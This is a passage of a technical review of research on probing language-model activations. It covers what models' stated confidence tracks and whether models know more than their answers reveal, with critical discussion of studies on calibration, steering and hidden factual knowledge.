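A probe can also succeed by detecting the model's confidence in its next word, which anyone with access to the output probabilities can see without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's performance this explains. The probe's target was the model's loss on each token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a high loss means a bad prediction. Carmichael computed the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, then recomputed it, controlling for the length of the activation vector and for output confidence, defined as the highest probability the model gave to any token.

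In the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed 60.3% of it on average (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Much of the overlap between loss and confidence is built into the target, because both come from the same probabilities. When a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.99, the loss is usually close to zero. The 60.3% figure therefore can't be applied to probes for truth or evidence grades, but it is a good reason to run the same controls on them.

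The correlation that remained after controls depended much more on model family than on size. In Qwen2.5, it stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In Llama, it dropped from 0.286 at 1 billion to 0.091 at 3 billion and 0.093 at 8 billion. It reached 0.313 in Mistral 7B, even though that model has the same number of layers and attention heads as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and vectors of the same length.

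To isolate the effect of architecture, Carmichael tested Pythia, a set of eight models trained on the same data with nearly the same procedure. The correlation was about 0.105 in the two models with 24 layers and 16 heads, which have 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. It was between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six, including one with 1 billion parameters. Carmichael concludes that the combination of layers and heads determines whether the signal survives training, but the evidence is thin. Two other Pythia models also share a combination, so if the eight results were in random order, the lowest two would come from a matching pair 7% of the time (2 of 28 possible pairs). A second run of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, on data without duplicates, gave 0.100, so the low value is repeatable, but this doesn't show what causes it.

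One of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's signals became harder to decode during training, even as the model's predictions improved. Its correlation fell from 0.314 after 1,000 training steps to 0.106 by the end of training.

As a precaution, Carmichael also scaled the training data with the vector length, using at least 350 tokens for each number in the vector. The clinical study did not, so its probes had 14 claims per number in the smallest Qwen3 model but fewer than 3 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

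A low value on Carmichael's measure doesn't rule out a good truth probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that a probe separated true from false statements about animals with an AUROC of 1.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.093 on Carmichael's measure. Conversely, the loss probes were near chance in three models (AUROC 0.50 to 0.57) when Carmichael applied them to fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

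### Stated confidence and output probability

The study of 30 models by Zhang and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with its output probability, neither of which needs a probe to measure. On individual questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. The correlation tended to rise with size among base models but stayed flat or fell among instruction-tuned models.

The paper attributes this to the range of values the models use. Small base models often gave a confidence of 8 or 10 whatever the question, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. Larger base models used more of the scale. In large instruction-tuned models, the output probability was nearly always close to 1, so it varied too little for stated confidence to track.

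Instruction tuning slightly raised the correlation but clearly worsened calibration, and it increased the distance between stated confidence and output probability from 0.241 to 0.271. On questions with free-text answers, where Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy instead of output probability, the instruction-tuned models usually had the stronger correlation. An instruction-tuned model may therefore be somewhat better at indicating which of its answers are shakier, but its stated confidence is still too high.

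Newer models were not consistently better. The correlation rose from 0.057 in Llama 3 to 0.126 in Llama 3.1 but fell from 0.340 in Qwen2.5 to 0.218 in Qwen3. The spread of stated confidence also rose in Llama and fell in Qwen. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, for example, its standard deviation on the ten-point scale fell from 1.23 in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3.

When Zhang and colleagues put all these factors into a regression, the averages and spreads of the scores generally mattered more than a model's size, family or training. A wider spread of stated confidence went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance. For example, suppose the output probabilities for three answers are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. A model that states 0.9 each time is off by only 0.05 on average, but its scores don't rank the answers. A model that states 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 ranks them correctly but is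 off by 0.25 on average. The regression is only descriptive, so it doesn't show that forcing a model to use more of the scale would help.

### How far the trends extend

The benefit of size is clearest for decoding truth, which improves with size across five model families and up to 72 billion parameters. Wu and Wei also fitted curves for truth and five safety-related tasks to smaller models, then used them to predict the error for larger ones. The predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases. The Qwen2.5 curve gives a truth error of about 0.03 for a model with a trillion parameters, but that is far larger than any model they tested.

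Evidence grades show no comparable trend with model size. AUROC rose by less than two points between 8 and 70 billion parameters in Llama and the medical Med42 models, and fell by more than five points between 0.6 and 14 billion in Qwen3. Carmichael's signal showed no consistent trend up to 32 billion. Stated confidence agreed more closely with output probability as size increased, but only in base models, which few people use directly.

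Little of this has been tested on closed frontier models, because outside researchers normally can't inspect their activations. The best evidence that truth is easier to decode in larger models comes from base models, while the public mostly uses models with extensive further training.

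## What a model's stated confidence tracks

Most people who use a language model cannot see its activations or output probabilities, so its stated confidence is their only measure of its uncertainty. In the 30 models that Zhang and colleagues studied, stated confidence was nearly unrelated to output probability on individual questions. Researchers have proposed four accounts of what it tracks instead. Stated confidence may lie along its own direction in the activations, separate from the model's chance of being right. The model may assess its answer as it finishes writing it, then retrieve that assessment later. Stated confidence may express how ready the model is to stand by the answer. Or a few components may push it towards high values. All four accounts concern a model's confidence in its own answers. None of the experiments asked models to grade evidence, so the results apply to stated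 evidence grades only by analogy.

### Asking for a number, a word or a hedge

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trace the practice of asking models for their confidence to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) followed. As Cacioli (2026) recounts in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, it found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their output probabilities, but were still overconfident when simply asked for it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of asking and found that calibration remained poor across them.

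Researchers usually ask a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Some instead ask it to choose a phrase, such as one of ten from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and convert the phrase to a number. Others look for hedges in the answer itself. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the uncertainty of an answer as 1 − P(claim | answer, question), where P is the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. If a model is asked for England's 29th largest city, the reply "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves the listener less sure than "Bournemouth" does. In practice, a second language model scores the uncertainty.

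These formats measure different things. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five Qwen2.5 models express their confidence on the same questions in three ways: as a number, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and decisions, and 0.247 between labels and decisions.

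The stated confidence scores had little variation to correlate with anything, because 87% of them were 90 or higher. They were also inconsistent with the models' decisions to answer or pass. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. The evidence for the four accounts comes from different formats, and a finding about one format may not hold for another.

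### A separate direction

Miao and Ungar argue that a model's chance of being right and its stated confidence lie along separate directions. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, using three prompts. The first asked the model only to solve a problem, the second asked it only to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, and the third asked for the rating and then the solution.

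Their accuracy probe was a ridge regression on activations from the end of the solution-only prompt. It predicted how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although on held-out problems it explained at most 55% of the variance. A similar probe on the rating-only prompt explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

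That cosine is weak evidence, since unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular too. Miao and Ungar also ran a more informative test. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy, deleted them from the activations, and could still predict stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before. The ten directions alone predicted at most 6% of the variance in stated confidence. So stated confidence depends little on the part of the activations that best predicts accuracy.

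A second comparison, which uses differences in means instead of regression weights, gives very different figures. The confidence direction is the difference in means between problems with high and low ratings, and the accuracy direction is the difference between problems with high and low accuracy. The cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". They suggest that a hard problem strongly activates directions associated with effort and that the model treats this as a sign of engagement, so its confidence rises on the problems it is most likely to get wrong.

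This is a hypothesis, and the name is misleading. The combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations are taken at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The two conditions therefore differ only in the request. The rating-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", while the combined prompt ends with instructions for setting out the solution.

Differences in means can also change sign easily, because they include everything that differs between the two groups of problems. Suppose the activations vary mainly with problem length, which correlates −0.5 with accuracy and +0.1 with stated confidence. Both differences in means then lie along the length direction but point opposite ways, so their cosine is close to −1. Yet if stated confidence and accuracy are related only through length, the correlation between them is only −0.05. If a new prompt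 changed the correlation between length and stated confidence from +0.1 to −0.1, the cosine would flip to nearly +1. Ridge regression discounts such shared variation, which helps explain why the two comparisons disagree. The correlation between ratings and accuracy under each prompt would measure any contamination more directly.

Miao and Ungar also steered the models. They asked for a confidence rating on each problem under 11 framings, including one that told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and subtracted the average activation behind low ratings from the average behind high ones. Adding the resulting vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45 to 86, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18. Comparing each problem only with itself controls for difficulty, but it does not control for the framing of the prompt, as they say it does, because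 the framing is what differs between the activations. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to be cautious, in which case it would probably be unrelated to accuracy whatever the model's ordinary confidence tracked.

Hedging also seems to correspond to a direction in a model's activations. In three models, Ji and colleagues took the average activations at the end of the questions that drew the most hedged answers and subtracted the average for those that drew the least hedged. The directions from three trivia datasets were very similar from the middle layers onward. Adding the direction during generation made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged. Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs hedging, but subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, and its effect on answers doesn't rule out others.

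They also compared hedging with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The correlation averaged about 0.3 across datasets in the three models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals probably weaken the correlation. A model that always replies "I don't know" hedges as much as possible, but its semantic entropy is zero because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B refused 5% of questions in the TriviaQA dataset, where the correlation was 0.59, and 43% in PopQA, where it was 0.05.

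### A stored assessment

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model forms the confidence it states. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt containing a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a confidence phrase, and a final colon, after which the model wrote the phrase. The model could work out its confidence at the colon by looking back at the question and answer, or it could assess the answer as soon as the answer was complete and retrieve the result at the colon.

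The model can't attend to later tokens, so its activation at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If changing that activation alters the rating as changing a stored assessment would, the model must have formed something like an assessment before the request.

Kumaran and colleagues found that steering the activation at the line break towards high or low confidence changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering the token just after the line break had no effect. When they copied the line-break activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, although the question and the answer were unchanged. Copying between two questions with high ratings had much less effect, so the copied activation carried information about confidence as well as about its own question.

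To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit. The digit changed in about 21% of cases when they stopped the colon from attending to the line break, but in only about 10% when they stopped it from attending to the question and the answer, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. This is good evidence that the stored assessment contributes to the rating. But most ratings stayed the same under every block, and blocking the line break had no effect with the longer prompt. They suggest that in the longer prompt the information travels through the hundred or more tokens in between. They also call retrieval the dominant route, which is harder to establish than that it contributes.

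Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the assessment reflects more than the output probability. A probe at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on output probability together explained 10%. The probe had an advantage because it could fit thousands of activation values to the ratings, but the gap is large. They infer that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. If so, the evaluation did not make the rating more accurate than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

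### Readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later study by the same lead author, argues that stated confidence mainly expresses how committed a model is to its answer. It proposes that the stored assessment also includes this commitment.

The experiment has two phases. First, the model answers a question and, in response to a separate prompt, rates how likely its answer is to be correct. Then it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to show the answer to a user or abstain by saying "I don't know". Nothing in the first phase mentions this choice. Kumaran could therefore test each measure of confidence twice on the same questions, once as a predictor of correctness and once as a predictor of the later decision. The gap is

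gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The table covers four models that answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in words | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence as a number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Output probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

Four reasoning models gave a similar result. For confidence expressed in words, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 model-dataset combinations, with a median of +0.16.

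We would also expect a positive gap from a model that merely estimates its chance of being right and applies a threshold. Suppose a model states its estimate and withholds every answer it rates below 0.5. Its stated confidence then predicts perfectly whether it will answer, with an AUROC of 1. If the estimate is poor, its AUROC for correctness might be only 0.65. The gap would be 0.35, even though the stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness.

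Kumaran tried to rule out this thresholded truth signal with a residual analysis. Kumaran used output probability to measure the model's evidence that its answer was correct, fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from it, and kept the residual, the part of stated confidence that the line did not explain. The residual for confidence in words still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of output probability that stated confidence did not explain predicted both the decision and correctness (0.63 and 0.69). Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, its residual would be noise and predict neither the decision nor correctness.

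That reasoning holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. But Kumaran describes the rival account as one in which the model abstains when its stated confidence, including the noise, falls below a threshold. Suppose stated confidence is t + n, where t is the evidence for correctness and n is unrelated noise, both with a standard normal distribution. If the model abstains whenever t + n is below zero, subtracting t leaves n, which has an AUROC of 0.83 for the decision and, if correctness depends only on t, 0.50 for correctness. A model with only a noisy estimate of its chance of being right would therefore show the same pattern as the real models.

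In some cases the residual tended to be lower for right answers than for wrong ones. Kumaran takes this as further evidence against the rival account, but the subtraction can also produce it. If stated confidence and output probability have something in common besides evidence of correctness, subtracting the fitted line removes more evidence of correctness than stated confidence contained.

The residual analysis shows that the rating and the decision share something beyond the evidence in output probability. This could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about the answer. Some of it may also come from the prompts, since the model gives both the rating and the decision after being shown the question again with its previous answer, while the output probability comes from when it first answered.

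Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B at the token just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice to abstain. These probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer options, scored 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appears after that point. This fits the stored-assessment account well, since the decision was largely predictable before the model was offered the choice. As with refusals, it is unsurprising that a model's own decision is easier to decode than correctness.

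The steering test used the same model. Kumaran took the difference between the average activations for high and low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with the equivalent direction for output probability. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. So information specific to stated confidence can influence the decision. Steering along the part specific to output probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the test doesn't show that stated confidence has a special link to the decision. Kumaran did not try this separation in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar.

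### A default toward high values

Models often state near-maximum confidence, and a readiness to commit doesn't explain why. In Cacioli's baseline test, Gemma 3 4B gave ceiling-level confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554), while a linear probe on its last layer separated them much better (AUROC 0.805).

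In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for overconfidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the bias towards high ratings as the average logit of six numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30. They then replaced wrong answers in the prompt with correct ones, kept the cases where this difference dropped sharply, and estimated how much each component contributed to the drop.

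Most of the effect came from a small group of components in the middle and late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components on one dataset were also in the top ten on the other two. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the effect in the two models.

The replacement might have lowered confidence because the new answer was correct or just because it was different. To find out, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B. The examples in the table are for a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, to which the model had wrongly answered "architect".

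| Replacement | Example | Average change in the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to what the model said and hardly at all to what is true. But a sincere estimate of correctness would do much the same. A model that thinks Feilden is an architect should doubt "politician" as much as "priest". The choice of cases also favours this result, because Zhao and colleagues kept only wrong answers that the model rated well above the correct ones. For wrong answers that the model rated below the correct ones, the same search produced a top ten with no components in common with the first.

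So the search itself shows which components of a model support high confidence ratings for its wrong answers. A general default towards high ratings would also affect right answers. Better evidence for such a default is that weakening the components improved calibration on whole datasets, including the questions the models had answered correctly.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, then disrupted parts of eight models. Disruptions that changed a model's accuracy mostly changed the probe's output as well, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from the same parts of the network as the answer. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the components behind the stated number and those behind the factual answer had only about three of their top ten in common. The two findings are compatible because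 *SCIURus* examined what a probe can detect about the model's chance of success, while Zhao and colleagues examined the number the model writes.

### Do the accounts conflict?

All four accounts could be true of the same model. It could assess its answer as it finishes writing, and that assessment could influence both its confidence rating and its decision to stand by the answer. Late components could then push the rating upwards, and the final rating might have little to do with accuracy. But this is a conjecture, since the evidence for the different parts comes from different models and different ways of asking.

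Miao and Ungar's findings are hard to combine with those of Kumaran and colleagues, partly because the models gave their ratings at different times. Miao and Ungar's models gave theirs before writing any solution, so they can't have retrieved an assessment of a finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 rate its confidence after answering, and found that steering just before the answer had no effect on the later rating. The near-zero overlap between accuracy and confidence that Miao and Ungar report may therefore not apply to ratings that follow an answer.

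Ghosh and colleagues measured how well stated confidence agreed with other signals across 30 combinations of model and task. Over the pooled test questions, stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the output of a probe on the activations. But the probe predicted whether the model's answers to the same question would vary from one sample to the next, not whether they were correct.

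After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately for every combination, the correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because some tasks are harder than others. If a model answers 10% of the questions in one task correctly and 80% in another, calibration moves both signals to around 0.1 on the first task and 0.8 on the second. The signals then correlate strongly even if neither distinguishes easy from hard questions within a task.

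Stated confidence also looked better than it was when judged only by calibration. On 842 questions where all the signals were available, its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a resolution of 0.032 against 0.064 for agreement. Resolution is Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)², where nₖ is the number of questions in a group with similar confidence, aₖ is the accuracy in that group, N is the total number of questions and a is the overall accuracy. It is zero if every group has the same accuracy.

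These results come from models of one family, with at most 7 billion parameters. In the eight models Kumaran tested, most of them much larger, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77, so at least some models' ratings contain useful information about correctness.

The disagreement is over what the model assesses. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored assessment as an evaluation of the answer, while Kumaran describes it as a readiness to commit that is only loosely tied to correctness. A mistaken evaluation and a misplaced readiness to commit would produce similar results in most of these experiments. Researchers should be able to distinguish them by telling a model, before asking for its confidence, that wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. An estimate of correctness should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect whether the answer is right,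 but a readiness to commit should fall.

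## Whether models know more than they say

Whatever stated confidence tracks, it often predicts correctness less well than a probe does. Researchers have found similar gaps between probes and answers for trivia, causal reasoning and clinical evidence, and many of them conclude that models know more than they say. A gap between two scores does not establish this by itself. The argument needs four premises:

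1. On the same items, a probe does better than the model's stated answer.
2. The probe gets its information from the model, and not from the wording of the input or the labels in the probe's training data.
3. The researcher asked the model the same question that the probe answers, in a form the model could answer.
4. The computation that writes the answer has access to the information.

Therefore, the model knows something that it doesn't say.

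Any of these can fail while the others hold. If the probe relies on the wording of the input, someone with no access to the model could do just as well. If the researcher asked the model a different question, a wrong answer reveals little about what the model knows. Information can also be present in a system without being useful to it, as a tree's age is present in its rings.

### Hidden factual knowledge

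Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give the argument its most careful form. They don't judge a model's knowledge by the one answer it happens to write. Instead, they score many candidate answers to the same question and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

If K is 1, every phrasing of the correct answer outscores every incorrect answer, which the paper calls full knowledge. A score is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

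One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
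| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

P(True) is the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so by this definition the model fully knows the answer. That is a generous use of "knows", because K measures only the order of the answers. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" a less than even chance of being correct and barely separates "Volvo" from "BMW Group".

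Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each, asking who someone is married to, who makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as it would be if K rose from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 14% in Llama 3 8B, 48% in Mistral 7B and 57% in Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

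This comparison avoids two common problems because it ranks answers to the same question. The question's difficulty can't help the probe, since it is the same for every candidate answer. A badly placed cutoff can't hurt the external scores either, because adding a constant to every score leaves K unchanged. The cutoff was a problem in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, where a small model answered YES to everything because its scores were all too high.

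On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because questions about spouses drew more than 200 distinct answers each on average, and a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first.

The practical benefit was small, however. When the models wrote their most probable next token each time, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Better ranking can't help much if the model hardly ever produces the correct answer.

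### When the model's own output does as well

Other studies also find that probes are more accurate than models' outputs. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among a model's sampled answers to trivia questions, using only questions with both correct and wrong samples. The probe chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 56% for picking the model's most frequent answer and 42% for picking at random.

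Each external score in *Inside-Out* judges one answer at a time, so none of them let the model compare candidates. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between a readout and an output score, using multiple-choice questions. The readout is a difference in means between correct and incorrect answers, fitted on 50 labelled questions. The output score is the probability the model gives to the text of each option. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the readout was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than the output score on ordinary factual benchmarks.

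This output score doesn't let the model compare the options either. A researcher could instead show the model all the options in a lettered list and ask it to pick one. Showing that a model can't express what it knows requires comparing the probe with the best way of asking, which may not be scoring each answer separately.

The readout's lead was larger, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* used P(True) as an output score and found that Qwen2-7B's activations clearly outperformed it only on those questions. On three ordinary datasets, P(True) separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple classifier on the activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the classifier scored 0.93. The paper attributes this to models stating popular misconceptions confidently, so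 that any score computed from the output reflects what the model believes, whether or not it is correct. The paper therefore doesn't claim that internal signals are better in general.

Even for misconceptions, the probe results don't establish that a model holds a correct answer it doesn't give. The TruthfulQA probes had trained on labelled misconceptions, so they could have learned what a misconception looks like. For instance, a flat denial might usually be the right answer to a question about a myth. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the probe still worked on new wordings of each answer, but it could have recognized the myths in those wordings too.

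Transfer results also weaken the case. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. They should have scored much higher if they had found a general signal for truth in the model. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, so a more general signal does seem to exist. The reverse test is more informative, because a probe trained only on ordinary questions can't have learned what a misconception looks like. Armstrong and colleagues found that their direction for ordinary factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA.

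### Disagreement without deception

Averages can also hide which answers the probe gets right. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with direct queries, which rank answers by output probability, in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Method | BoolQ (yes-no questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
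| Query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

They sorted the disagreements into three groups. In what they call confabulation, the query is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the query on others. The third group, which they call "deception" in quotation marks, covers cases where the probe is confidently right and the query confidently wrong. They add that even this would not be enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

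Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. This does not fit well with the view that the activations contain the truth and the output distorts it. It also explains why averaging helped on SciQ, where each method corrected some of the other's mistakes.

Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the queries did no better than guessing on that dataset. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and suspect that better prompts would have changed the results, especially on CREAK, so the apparent deception there may partly reflect the prompt they used.

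### Where the probe's information comes from

A probe can score well by learning facts from its training labels or by detecting properties of the text that any reader could see. To prevent the first, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and works in the training questions out of the test questions. To check for the second, they trained classifiers on word weights and on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Given equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, these classifiers were right 50.5% and 49.8% of the time, while the probe was right 64.0%.

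The test rules out shortcuts based on individual words, but a better reader might find others. For example, names suggest nationalities and periods, which help to judge whether two people could have married. The probe may also partly detect how natural an answer is for the model, because its correct training examples were answers the model had written by always choosing the most probable token, while its incorrect ones were sampled at high randomness. This can't fully explain the probe's performance, since output probability measures naturalness more directly but ranked the answers less well.

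*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that whether probes outperform text-based predictors depends on which predictor they are compared with. The probes predicted whether an answer would be correct from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reply. They beat a word-count classifier given the same text by 0.118 in AUROC, but they did not beat every text-based predictor across different questions. They still had some success at telling apart two answers to the same question.

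In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations added little overall beyond what features of the prompt provided, and they did 2.5 points worse than those features on questions about obscure subjects.

The text of a model's answer can predict whether the answer is correct even better than the prompt can. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write logical conclusions themselves, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter model's conclusion was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Many wrong conclusions were fragments that a reader could easily spot. The researchers had earlier labelled the conclusions by matching keywords, and with those labels there was almost no gap, with the probe scoring 0.856 and the text features 0.870.

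The best evidence that a probe adds something to the text therefore comes from comparing texts that are mostly the same. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses pairs of such texts to study how diagnostic evidence bears on different causal questions. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B had a balanced accuracy of 65.9% and got both members right in 21 of 49 pairs. Taking the model's highest-scoring option as its answer gave a balanced accuracy of 43.4% and got four pairs right. Three text-only baselines also did worse than the probe. A classifier trained on the model's four option logits got fewer than half as many pairs right as the probe, which is a useful comparison because both learned from labelled examples. Still, the probe failed on more than half of the pairs, and whether evidence counts for or against an explanation is a separate question from how strong the evidence is.

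### Asking the same question

Hundreds or thousands of labels show a probe exactly what the researcher wants, while a model usually gets one sentence of instructions. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by training GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples. The trained model scored 6.9 points higher than a probe of the original model on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, and only 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

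The wording of the question can matter just as much. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked Yes/No questions about cause and effect. In every model, a probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the story supports. The models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

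However, the models could often express the answer in another format. When Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two arrows, labelled A and B, that pointed in opposite directions between the two events, it scored 0.988, compared with 0.263 on the ordinary Yes/No question. They conclude that the Yes/No format is at fault. If so, the gap is a real failure of that format, but the model can still state what it knows when asked another way.

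Even that conclusion is uncertain. Choosing between two arrows differs slightly from deciding whether one thing causes another, because it leaves out the possibility that neither causes the other. Ding and Zhang also concede that their original labels were partly confounded with the format of the question, and they rely on a smaller set of controlled items. On those items, both the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's Yes/No answers were right every time, so the large gap comes from the items with weaker controls. The controlled items may also have been easier, since they were built to separate causation from association and not to contradict common sense.

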